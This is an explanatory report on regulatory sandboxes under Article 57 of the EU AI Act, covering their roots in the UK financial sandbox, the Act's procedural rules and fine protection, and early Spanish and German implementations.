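# AI regulatory sandboxes under Article 57 of the EU AI Act

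## What a regulatory sandbox is and how the idea moved from finance to AI law

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which firms try out an innovation for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Article 57 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the general law on AI that the European Union adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one such scheme for AI systems. The deadline is 2 August 2027, a year later than originally set. Article 57 opens Chapter VI of the Act, on measures in support of innovation. Article 3(55) defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework, set up by a public authority, in which a company can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system, where appropriate in real-world conditions. The work takes place before the system goes on the market and follows a written plan agreed between the company and the authority.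 Participation is voluntary for companies.

The Act bans some AI practices. Among the systems it allows, the strictest requirements apply to *high-risk AI systems*, which belong to categories such as recruitment or medical devices. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, for money or free of charge. A company that plans to do this is a prospective provider. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether the system meets the requirements.

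National *competent authorities* supervise the sandboxes, and only they can set up the national sandboxes that Article 57 requires. The term covers market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems on the market and can act against them, and notifying authorities, which approve the outside bodies that carry out some conformity assessments. The authority that advises a company in a sandbox may therefore police its product later.

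### What a sandbox is not

The word "sandbox" comes from computing. Programmers use an isolated environment to run suspicious code or probe security software for weaknesses without endangering the host machine, according to the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020). A regulatory sandbox need not involve a software environment. *Begleitforschung zum „Pilotprojekt KI-Reallabor“*, the final report by ZEVEDI, a research centre of the state of Hesse, describes a German trial run in 2025 in which two companies with medical products spent about five months in a simulated AI Act sandbox. They did no technical testing because neither had test data on a secure legal footing. They worked with the authorities on the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and its data protection law.

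A regulatory sandbox helps companies work out what the rules require of a product to which nobody has yet applied them. A company that mainly wants to know whether its system works needs a test facility, which the EU provides separately. *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes* (Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which are physical or virtual sites for trying out mature AI products, and its AI Factories, which supply high-performance computing. A sandbox can cooperate with both. ZEVEDI would admit to a sandbox only companies facing legal uncertainty that other firms share and that an outside lawyer could not easily resolve.

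Genicot (2025), in *Implementing AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, points out that the AI Act does not explicitly permit departures from its rules inside a sandbox. The flexibility it does offer comes from limits on penalties. German terminology could easily lead readers to think that the Act lifts its own rules there. The German text calls a sandbox a *Reallabor* ("real-world laboratory"), which is also the general German word for practical trials of new technology. A different term, *Experimentierklausel* (experimentation clause), refers to a provision that allows authorities to suspend legal requirements for a time so that they can try out new procedures and rules under near-real conditions.

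This makes the AI Act's version somewhat unusual, because many people see exemptions as the purpose of a sandbox. ForHumanity's *Europe's AI Sandboxes* (2024) includes a special exemption, allowance or other time-limited exception in its definition of a regulatory sandbox. In practice, sandboxes vary more than this definition suggests. In a survey that the World Bank cites, 52% of regulators granted temporary waivers from full licensing and required full authorisation once testing ended. A regulator can also leave every rule in place and use the sandbox to explain to a firm how the rules apply to its product. Specialists are inconsistent about exemptions too. World Bank staff write that sandboxes provide no exemptions from existing law, then list exemptions among the available tools in the next sentence.

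### The British model

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom, popularised the term "regulatory sandbox". The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already been running Project Catalyst, a programme for consumer-friendly financial innovation, since 2012, and the FCA cited the Bureau's policy on no-action letters as similar to one of its own ideas.

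The FCA drew up its plan at the Treasury's request and published it in November 2015. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) describes the scheme as a "safe space" for trying out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". One of its examples is automated investment advice. A firm could offer its algorithm to a limited number of customers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any money moved.

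When the FCA asked firms what held them back, start-ups without a licence and firms that already had one gave different answers. A start-up had to pay for the whole authorisation process before it could find out whether anybody wanted its product. For these firms the FCA proposed a *restricted authorisation*, a licence only to run the test, with the restrictions to be lifted once the firm could meet the full requirements. Licensed firms worried about later enforcement. They could get individual guidance on how a rule applied to their test, a waiver of a particular rule, or a letter in which the FCA promised to take no enforcement action over the test as long as the firm kept to the agreed conditions. The FCA could not waive requirements that came from the legislation of the EU, which later took up the sandbox idea itself.

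The no-action letter bound only the FCA, and a firm remained liable to its customers. Article 57(12) of the AI Act similarly protects participants who act in good faith from administrative fines but leaves them liable for damage.

Applications to the FCA's sandbox opened in June 2016, and the first cohort entered on 7 November. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two cohorts, 50 were accepted and 41 went on to test. Each had a case officer and an exit plan for ending the test with minimal harm to customers. The tool the FCA used most was restricted authorisation. It also added safeguards to suit each test. For example, it often required firms that used digital currencies to send customers' money abroad to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

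Other financial regulators copied the model quickly. *Building Fintech Ecosystems* (Buckley et al., 2020) lists Australia, Hong Kong, Abu Dhabi, Canada, Denmark, Malaysia and Singapore among the early followers. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 sandboxes for financial technology ("fintech") in 57 countries, about 70% of them in emerging and developing economies. More than half were set up in 2018 and 2019. The idea also spread to transport, energy, telecommunications and health, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament's research service. Britain and Norway had sandboxes for AI products by 2022.

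AI had already been used in the financial schemes. The World Bank describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examined Upstart, a lender that judged creditworthiness using machine learning and unusual data, such as an applicant's education. The Bureau had given Upstart a no-action letter on the law against discrimination in lending. It had the same loan applications run through a traditional model and Upstart's model, and reported in 2019 that Upstart's approved 27% more borrowers at interest rates 16% lower.

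### What studies of financial sandboxes measured

The best-known study, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, followed the funding of British fintech firms from 2014 to mid-2019. Because the regulator picks sandbox firms for their promise, simply comparing them with all other firms would overstate the sandbox's effect. The study instead compared firms already inside with firms admitted later, using five cohorts that entered at different dates. In this sample of 56 firms, it found that entry raised the capital a firm took in by about 15%. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, which is the source of the often-quoted "50%" increase. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, gave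 almost the same result.

The 15% is an average over all quarters, including the great majority in which firms raised nothing, so it reflects both raising money more often and raising larger amounts. The gain also faded after about two years. The researchers think admission helps partly by signalling a firm's quality to investors who know little about it, and partly by lowering the cost of dealing with regulation. They support this with the finding that the effects were larger for small and young firms, and smaller where the chief executive had a background in law. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms survived more often and patented more.

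Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same British scheme but disagree with Cornelli and colleagues about whether it helped the firms admitted. They matched each sandbox start-up with one similar outsider, giving 46 pairs for company accounts and 38 for fundraising. The sandbox firms did better than the outsiders, but no better after the sandbox than before it, which suggests that the FCA picked strong companies and did not necessarily make them stronger. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a modest benefit, so it does not refute Cornelli and colleagues, though it does make their 15% look less secure. Hellmann and colleagues did find a clear pattern outside the sandbox. After one start-up entered, more new firms appeared in the same industry and the other start-ups there raised more money. They read this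 as a spillover, because once a regulator has accepted one firm's solution, competitors know that they can copy it.

The World Bank's review was broader and looser, drawing on case studies, interviews and surveys of regulators. About half of the authorities said live testing had led them to change a regulation, and 73% said running a sandbox had built their expertise, though these are regulators' opinions of their own projects. The review also found evidence that firms often need less than a sandbox. Singapore's financial regulator gave guidance to some 140 firms in connection with its sandbox, and 75% of the applications were withdrawn or ended with permission to go ahead without one. In the countries surveyed, the vast majority of contacts between regulators and innovators happened outside the sandbox. Some authorities opened a sandbox and received no applications.

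None of this research measured harm to consumers. Cornelli and colleagues write that it was too early to evaluate effects on consumers or on financial stability. Hellmann and colleagues looked at company size, funding and market entry. The World Bank found no recorded complaint against a sandbox firm in any country, but complaints are easy to miss if nobody asks for them, and the Bank suggested that regulators might survey customers after a test. The FCA reported that every test had kept to its standard safeguards, which describes procedure rather than effects on consumers. It thought it was too early to draw robust conclusions even about competition, the scheme's main purpose.

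*Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that supporters of AI sandboxes cite the British fundraising results as evidence that the model works. Those results are weaker evidence for AI than for finance. Most firms in the FCA's sandbox could not legally trade without its authorisation, and the sandbox gave them a quicker way to get it. This was probably the most valuable benefit for British start-ups, and an AI sandbox cannot offer it because the AI Act has no general licence for providers. An AI sandbox can still reduce uncertainty about the rules, and if that was what attracted investors, some of the effect may carry over. The harms also differ, since a refund makes good a lost transfer, but there is no equally simple remedy for an applicant whom a recruitment system wrongly rejected.

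### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The European Parliament asked for regulatory sandboxes in several resolutions from 2019 on. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, then included AI regulatory sandboxes in its proposal for the AI Act, which it adopted on 21 April 2021 (Council of the EU, *Preparation for the trilogue*, 2023). The proposal then went to the Council, which represents the national governments, and to the Parliament. Each had to settle its own position before the two could negotiate.

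The Council adopted its position first, in December 2022, according to the chronology in Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), and its vote was unanimous. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Council's text gave member states more flexibility in setting up sandboxes. It described a sandbox as a place where providers could test systems for a set period without necessarily complying with the regulatory framework. That description is much closer to a German experimentation clause than to the final law.

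The European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June, and the three institutions began negotiating. Sandboxes do not seem to have been hard to agree on. Only two rounds of talks had taken place when Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the bill, briefed colleagues on 19 September 2023. Parliament and the Council were already near a deal on the sandbox chapter, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament and EU Council negotiators close in on agreement*.

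The AI Act made sandboxes compulsory in 2024, including for governments that had wanted discretion in 2022. Several other EU laws of that year, on subjects from net-zero technology to cyber resilience, also provide for sandboxes, but Genicot calls the AI Act the most ambitious of them because it requires one in every member state. The Act also protects companies from fines, though it does not exempt them from the rules. This protection is in Article 57(12), whose wording Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* reproduces. Both provisions became law in 2024, but it is less certain at which stage of the negotiations each entered the text.

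## What Article 57 requires and what a participating company gets

### What each state must set up

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, as amended, a member state can run its compulsory national sandbox alone or jointly with other states, or join an existing sandbox if that gives it equivalent national coverage. Each state must ensure that its competent authorities put sufficient resources into the work, but the article sets no minimum budget, staff or number of participants. A government could probably meet the August 2027 deadline with a very small scheme. It might find it harder to satisfy Article 58, which requires common rules to ensure that sandboxes allow broad and equal access and keep up with demand.

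When the authority sets up a sandbox, it must tell the AI Office, the European Commission's office for supervising parts of the Act. The AI Office publishes a list of planned and existing sandboxes. The authority reports on the sandbox's progress one year after it starts and every year until it closes. These reports include incidents, lessons and any changes to the Act that the authority recommends. The authority must put the reports or summaries of them online.

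Other sandboxes are optional. Member states may add regional or local ones, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, may open one for those institutions. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) added Article 57(3a), which allows the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises under Article 75(1). These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's developer or another company in the same group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise systems in several areas, including regulated products such as medical devices, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

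A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model belongs in a national sandbox. If the model's developer built the same tool, the AI Office would be responsible for it. The EU-level sandbox must give priority to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and slightly larger "small mid-caps", although many of the systems it covers come from very large companies.

### The common rules

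Article 58 requires the Commission to set detailed rules for all these sandboxes in an implementing regulation. The Commission presented a draft in December 2025 and, in its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, invited comments until 13 January 2026. The EDPS (2026) sent formal comments on 6 March. According to Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks the legislation, the Commission adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day.

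The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is still useful for seeing how a project would run, though the adopted articles may differ in details such as time limits. The recitals changed in several places. For example, authorities were originally supposed to take account of templates from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, but under the final recitals they should apply the templates and adjust them only where strictly necessary.

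### From application to sandbox plan

Suppose a start-up with twelve employees has built a system that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Recruitment is a high-risk category, and the company hopes to start selling it in 2028. The company wants to check whether the ranking disadvantages ethnic minorities, but few CVs state the applicant's ethnicity. Under the Digital Omnibus, a provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The start-up does not know whether tests on invented CVs would be adequate.

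In March 2027 the start-up applies to its national sandbox, which has opened early. A logistics company that will try out the system applies with it, since Article 58 allows joint applications with *deployers*, organisations that use an AI system. The authority must decide within three months. As an SME, the start-up pays nothing except possibly "exceptional costs", which the draft defined as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. Larger companies may have to pay for the service, and the final recitals cap their fees at the actual cost.

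An eligible company can still fail to get a place. Under the Commission's draft, authorities would consider whether the applicant had a specific regulatory or practical problem, how much others could learn from the case, its public benefit, its maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system was. The final recitals reproduced by Europalov also count new ways of complying with the law or protecting fundamental rights as innovation, so although software that ranks CVs is hardly new, a good method of testing it for ethnic bias without ethnic data might qualify. SMEs with an office or branch in the EU have priority if they meet the criteria, and rejected applicants can appeal.

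Once the authority has accepted the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan had to include an end date, the aims of the project, the legal requirements under examination, safeguards against risk and, where needed, a procedure for reporting serious incidents. It also had to state whether the system processed personal data. The two could change the plan later if both agreed. The Act sets no maximum length for a project, which should last as long as its complexity and scale justify.

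During the project, the authority explains what it expects and how the start-up can meet the requirements. It also helps identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Because CVs contain personal data, the data protection authority must take part too. Article 59 lets certain public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but a commercial recruitment tool would probably not qualify. The start-up gets an answer about invented CVs from the officials who may later inspect its product. This makes the answer more useful than a law firm's opinion, although Article 57 does not oblige a court to agree with it.

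### Testing on real applicants

The start-up begins with invented CVs and by September wants to test the system on people applying to the logistics company. Under Article 58(4), the authority and the participants must specifically agree on the terms of such a test, including safeguards for fundamental rights, health and safety. They might agree that the test will stop after 500 applications and that recruiters will see the ranking only after drawing up their own shortlist, so that it cannot prevent anyone from getting an interview.

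A company can also test high-risk systems on real people without joining a sandbox. Under Article 60, it submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and registers the test in an EU database. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved where national law provides for tacit approval; elsewhere it must wait for authorisation. The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. Article 61 requires the company to get informed consent from the people involved beforehand. This route can be quicker than waiting three months for a place in a sandbox, but the company gets no exit report and no protection from fines.

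The consent rule in Article 61 applies to tests under Article 60. Inside a sandbox, how well job applicants are protected depends more on what the authority negotiates and on data protection law. It is not entirely clear how much of Article 60 applies in a sandbox. Since the Digital Omnibus, a sandbox plan must incorporate the Article 60 testing plan "where applicable". But the Act's definition of real-world testing refers to the conditions in "Article 57 or 60", which suggests that a sandbox test has to meet only those in Article 57. To be safe, an authority could write a consent requirement into the plan.

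The Digital Omnibus also widened testing outside sandboxes. Article 60 used to cover only the categories listed in Annex III to the Act, such as recruitment, and now also covers AI in products such as toys and medical devices. A new Article 60a covers products such as cars, aircraft and machinery, for which separate laws will set the AI requirements. Under Article 60a, each member state chooses whether to allow tests. If it does, it must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require the company to agree a testing plan with the authority, so the authority's silence does not count as approval. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*, the new provisions have applied since 2 August 2026. Sandboxes are open to cars, aircraft and machinery only once the laws on those products include the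 Act's high-risk requirements.

### When the authority can stop a test

Suppose the test shows that the system ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. Article 57(11) requires "adequate mitigation" of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development and testing. The start-up might remove names from the CVs and retrain the system, then find that it now infers applicants' origins from their schools and languages. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office.

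The draft implementing regulation also allowed suspension when a company broke the conditions in its sandbox plan or gave good reasons for stopping. The authority keeps its ordinary supervisory and corrective powers throughout. Article 57(11) requires it to use its discretion with the aim of supporting innovation but does not set out how to weigh that aim against a risk it has found, so two authorities could reasonably decide the same case differently.

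### What the exit report does

If the project finishes in January 2028, the authority writes an exit report on what the start-up did, the results and the lessons. The draft gave the authority two months to write it. If the start-up asks, the authority also provides written proof of the activities the start-up completed successfully. The start-up can use both documents as evidence that it complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities and *notified bodies*, the outside organisations that carry out some conformity assessments, must take them "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

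Neither document certifies compliance. According to the final recitals reproduced by Europalov, leaving a sandbox does not amount to approval to sell the system and creates no presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to assume that the provider complies unless they have evidence to the contrary. A provider does get that presumption if it follows the EU's harmonised technical standards. If the start-up's system turns out to discriminate after launch, the market surveillance authority can act against it even if the exit report was favourable.

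The promise of a faster conformity assessment means little for the CV-screening system, because the start-up will assess it itself. According to a recital of the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones listed in Annex III that involve a notified body. The start-up can still reuse its sandbox tests in its own assessment, and any later inspector has to give the sandbox report some weight. A medical device company has more to gain, because its product often goes to a notified body.

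The authority may publish the exit report only if it and the company both explicitly agree, so competitors with the same legal question may never see the answer. Even the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board need the company's agreement to read the report. The draft partly addressed this by letting authorities publish key findings without confidential information, and by presuming that they could disclose anything the company had not marked as confidential in its sandbox plan.

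### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not impose administrative fines on prospective providers for infringing the AI Act if they observe the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law was "actively involved" in supervising the system in the sandbox and gave guidance on how to comply.

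The protection covers only administrative fines. An authority can still issue a warning or order changes to the system, and member states may attach criminal penalties to the Act's prohibitions. The logistics company is in a weaker position than the start-up because it is a deployer. Deployers may join an application, but the sentence on fines under the AI Act does not mention them.

In 2027 the AI Act gives authorities few grounds to fine the start-up anyway. The requirements for high-risk systems in recruitment apply only from 2 December 2027. Even after that date, most of them apply to systems that have been put on the market or into service. The Act does not cover development and testing before that stage, except for testing in real-world conditions. A real-world test that meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60 does not count as putting the system on the market or into service.

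The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and most of them cover using a system as well as selling it. If the start-up added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from video interviews, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace could apply. Article 57(12) has no exception for banned practices, so a company that relied in good faith on mistaken advice about a borderline feature would seem to have protection. A badly run test that failed to meet the conditions in Article 57 might also count, after 2 December 2027, as putting a high-risk system into service without a conformity assessment. But a company that ran such a test would probably already have broken its sandbox plan and lost its protection.

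Data protection law is a more practical worry because it applies as soon as the start-up processes the first real CV, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The extension to other laws may therefore be worth more to the start-up than the protection under the AI Act, although it is unclear how far the Act can restrict fines under other laws. The start-up should also check what the data protection authority has agreed to do, because Article 57(10) requires that authority to be "associated" with the sandbox, which may fall short of active involvement and guidance. The start-up remains fully responsible for complying with any law that no authority supervises in the sandbox.

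### Three hard cases

If the start-up runs its system on 5,000 real applications when the plan allowed 500, it has not observed the plan and cannot claim the protection. Article 57(12) makes no exception for small or accidental departures, because "in good faith" applies to following guidance, not to observing the plan. An authority might overlook a trivial slip, but it does not have to. The start-up could still be fined only if it had infringed some law, most likely data protection law if it had no legal basis for processing the other 4,500 applications. It would have done better to ask the authority to change the plan first.

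In another version of the test, the start-up does everything the authority asked, but a recruiter looks at the ranking too early and a qualified applicant loses an interview. She can claim compensation under the ordinary law on liability, and Article 57(12) gives the start-up no defence. Evidence that the start-up followed official guidance might help to show that it took reasonable care, but this would only matter where liability depends on fault. Article 57 does not require participants to carry insurance, so even if her claim succeeds, she may struggle to collect compensation from a company with twelve employees.

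It is less certain whether existing providers are protected from fines. Article 57(12) makes "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage but mentions only "prospective providers" when it rules out fines. Read literally, it gives a company that already sells an AI system no protection from fines. This should not matter if the company enters the sandbox with a separate new product, because it is still only a prospective provider of that product. The problem arises when the company brings in a CV-screening system that is already on the market, which the draft implementing regulation allowed if the company planned to modify the system substantially.

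Such a company could argue that it is a prospective provider of the modified version, and that lawmakers would be unlikely to invite existing providers into sandboxes and then deny them the main legal protection. An authority could reply that the same paragraph uses both "providers" and "prospective providers", so lawmakers presumably left the first term out of the protection on purpose. The company seems to have the better argument for the version it is developing under the sandbox plan, but a poor one for the version its customers already use.

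Whether the fine protection covers existing providers will matter more after 2 December 2027. Under the amended rules, a recruitment system that was on the market before that date stays outside the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly. The modification that gets a company into the sandbox could therefore also bring its product under those requirements. Until a court settles the question, an existing provider would be wise to ask the authority to confirm in the terms of participation that the protection applies.

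## What member states have set up so far

In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, Spain was the only member state with an AI regulatory sandbox in operation. Five others were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. This is the latest official breakdown, which Marcelin took from a legal scholar's count for the parliamentary briefing published in early 2026. It covers 26 of the 27 member states. In May 2026, The Regulatory Review still reported one operating sandbox.

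Spain closed its sandbox on 12 June 2026 and plans to open others. Unless another country had started one in the previous few weeks, the closure left the EU without a running sandbox.

Strictly speaking, Spain has not had an Article 57 sandbox. It set up its scheme, a forerunner of those sandboxes, under a national decree and finished it seven weeks before the Act's sandbox provisions took effect on 2 August 2026. Participants could not rely on the Act's protection from fines, and authorities did not have to give weight to their results in later conformity assessments. This made little difference at the time because the Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply to them.

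Several data protection authorities also run sandboxes. France's has done so since 2021. In 2024, Denmark's opened one for AI projects with the national Agency for Digital Government, and Luxembourg's started its own. Participants mainly get advice on data protection law. Such a sandbox satisfies Article 57 only if the state makes its authority a competent authority under the AI Act and the sandbox covers the Act's rules. It could still give a country a head start, because its officials already have practice in choosing cases and advising companies they may later inspect.

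Planned sandboxes are harder to count than open ones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, described its 2025 overview of national preparations, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, as a work in progress and asked readers to send in missing information about their own authorities. The list that the AI Office must publish should eventually make it unnecessary to collect information this way.

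### Why the deadline moved

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The proposal would add an optional EU-level sandbox to Article 57, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). On 13 March 2026 the Council, whose governments had to build the national sandboxes, adopted a negotiating position that moved their deadline back sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The Council of the EU's *Council Agrees Position to Streamline Rules on Artificial Intelligence* lists this extension among the Council's own amendments to the proposal.

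Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a deal on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Two parliamentary committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The final text gives member states until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox, four months less than the Council had wanted. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

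Official websites give conflicting dates. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* still lists the sandbox deadline as 2 December 2027, which the Council proposed but which was not adopted. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, has the right deadline but gives 29 May as the date the two institutions adopted the regulation. This report uses the dates in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

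The recitals of the European Union regulation attribute the delay of the high-risk requirements to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise the rules. They give no reason for the new sandbox date. The delay in setting up authorities probably explains much of the sandbox delay too, since a state cannot open an Article 57 sandbox before it has a competent authority to run it. States also lacked the common rules that the Commission had to adopt under Article 58. Marcelin warned that states would have to design their sandboxes and train staff without these rules. The Commission adopted them in November 2026, three months after the original deadline for opening sandboxes.

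The original Act set the same date, 2 August 2026, for the sandboxes and for the high-risk requirements in areas such as recruitment. The Council's version would have moved both to 2 December 2027. Under either version, a national sandbox could have opened on the day companies had to comply. The final law sets the sandbox deadline four months earlier than the Council wanted, which gives companies a short time to use a sandbox before they must comply. If a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months to answer an application, a recruitment software company will have about a month left before the requirements apply. A manufacturer of medical devices has until August 2028 and could still finish a project in time.

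### Spain

Spain created the legal basis for its sandbox with Royal Decree 817/2023 in November 2023, about a month before the Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the AI Act. It invited applications in December 2024 and chose twelve high-risk systems in April 2025.

Spain's call drew 44 applications, with 18 SMEs and six start-ups among the applicants, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). The ministry selected twelve systems from Spanish companies working in essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products.

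The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, a ministry department, led Spain's sandbox with support from the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), a market surveillance authority. In three phases, participants received training and advice on their obligations, analysed and adapted their systems, and checked them against the Act.

The last phase consisted of simulated conformity assessments. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), the companies examined their documentation and governance, covering how they managed risks, whether they could trace their data and how people would oversee the system. They also measured technical performance, including robustness, error rates and bias between demographic groups. The exercise was close to a full rehearsal for companies that will have to assess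 their own products, as most providers of recruitment systems will.

The main public result is a set of 16 guides the government published in December 2025, while the sandbox was still running. Two introduce the Act, thirteen cover technical requirements such as risk management and cybersecurity, and the last is a checklist tool. The guides are not binding, and AESIA said it would update them once the Digital Omnibus became law.

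The Spanish guides are more useful because the EU's harmonised standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. In the meantime, a small company could use the guides for practical instructions on topics such as data governance. Unlike harmonised standards, the guides create no presumption of conformity.

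Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme, and the ministry gave their teams diplomas at the closing event in June 2026. It did not say why the twelfth dropped out, how any system scored in its tests, how many changed as a result, or whether any reached the market faster. The two official accounts come from bodies that ran or helped run the scheme, and neither mentions an independent evaluation.

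An evaluation could compare the twelve participants with the applicants who did not get a place. However, the government presumably picked the stronger candidates, a problem that also affected studies of the British financial sandbox. Twelve participants are also too few for a statistical comparison to be conclusive. Interviews with both groups about their compliance spending and the changes they made to their products would probably be more informative.

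The next Spanish sandboxes depend on an AI bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026. The bill would let other market surveillance and notifying authorities open sandboxes in the sectors they supervise. The authorities responsible for policy in those sectors and for fundamental rights would have to take part in every sandbox. The bill would also bring Spain closer to the model in Article 57, in which the supervisor is in charge and the ministry has a smaller role. AESIA has announced new calls for applications under the bill.

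### Germany

The German pilot was a simulation and much smaller. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates Germany's energy and telecommunications networks, started it in May 2025 with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The Bundesnetzagentur used the pilot to prepare for running the national sandbox, a role it expected to be given. A draft law from September 2025 would make it responsible for that sandbox.

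The organisers worked with the two medical device companies for about five of the pilot's seven months. Each company had a work schedule instead of a sandbox plan. The officials met regularly to discuss progress, and called in specialists from other authorities, trade associations and universities when a question fell outside their field. At the end, each company received an exit report containing recommendations, partly in the form of a roadmap, and a record of the work. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the pilot also produced a general document on what the high-risk requirements mean for medical devices that use AI.

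The organisers could not test these early-stage products, so the pilot provides evidence about how authorities can organise advice, but not about whether they can supervise a test on patients or spot a dangerous model.

ZEVEDI, which accompanied the project, concluded from this that a company should arrive with planning documents, technical documentation and testable software, and that the authority should check before admission that suitable data are available. It also concluded that the product must not be finished, because the company would then have little room to change it. The pilot's own two cases would have struggled to meet this standard. ZEVEDI also suggests an alternative that would have suited them better, in which a sandbox offers different services at different stages, such as an early study of whether a product is legally feasible and a technical trial shortly before launch.

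ZEVEDI wants authorities to publish clear criteria for selecting cases of shared legal uncertainty. Authorities may follow industrial policy when choosing participants, as long as they do not give them an unjustified advantage over competitors. Although SMEs have priority, ZEVEDI thinks a good sandbox also needs some large, experienced companies, because they will bring some of the cases from which regulators could learn most. An authority with few places will sometimes have to choose between helping a small company and taking a more instructive case.

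The two companies in the pilot hoped above all for advice, and many firms expect more of it from such projects than the authorities can give. Officials may explain which requirements apply and what they expect to see, but they do not provide legal advice in the strict sense, and ZEVEDI recommends telling applicants so at the outset. The line is hard to draw in practice. If a company asks whether its software counts as high-risk, an official can help it work through the classification, which ZEVEDI lists among the services of a sandbox, but the company cannot treat the official as its lawyer. The two companies did get contact with experts across several levels of government and help in finding out which authority was responsible for what, which ZEVEDI considers an important practical benefit of the pilot.

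Confidentiality remained an unsolved problem. Companies cared a great deal about it, yet the authority is supposed to turn each case into lessons for everyone. If a competitor applies the following year with the same question, it is unclear how much the authority may use of what it learned from the first company's technical files. ZEVEDI recommends publishing a short anonymised summary of every case. It also noted that lessons are hard to pass on to lawmakers, because German market surveillance authorities often belong to the individual states, while the laws come from Berlin and Brussels. It proposes regular policy briefs, perhaps quarterly, that combine the findings from several cases.

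These recommendations are sensible, but they rest on two cases, and ZEVEDI is not fully independent because the Hessian ministry that helped run the pilot also funds it. In its final report, ZEVEDI is frank about what did not happen, but it does not measure whether the companies saved time or money. It could hardly have done so, because both products were still far from the market.

### The EU-funded pilots

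EUSAiR is a two-year project, funded by the EU's Digital Europe programme, that supports the creation of AI sandboxes. Between October 2025 and June 2026 it offered pilots in which companies could check their systems against the AI Act in real or simulated environments, with expert help. Companies of any size and sector could apply throughout. The Bundesnetzagentur, which advertised the pilots to German companies, put the capacity at up to 90 cases, but the number of companies that took part may have been much lower.

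| Scheme | Who ran it | Who could enter | How many took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish sandbox, April 2025 to June 2026 | A ministry department, supported by AESIA | Companies of any size with a high-risk system, through a competitive call | 12 systems chosen from 44 applications, 11 finished |
| German pilot, from May 2025 | The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and Hesse's digital ministry | Medical device companies that the organisers recruited | 2 companies |
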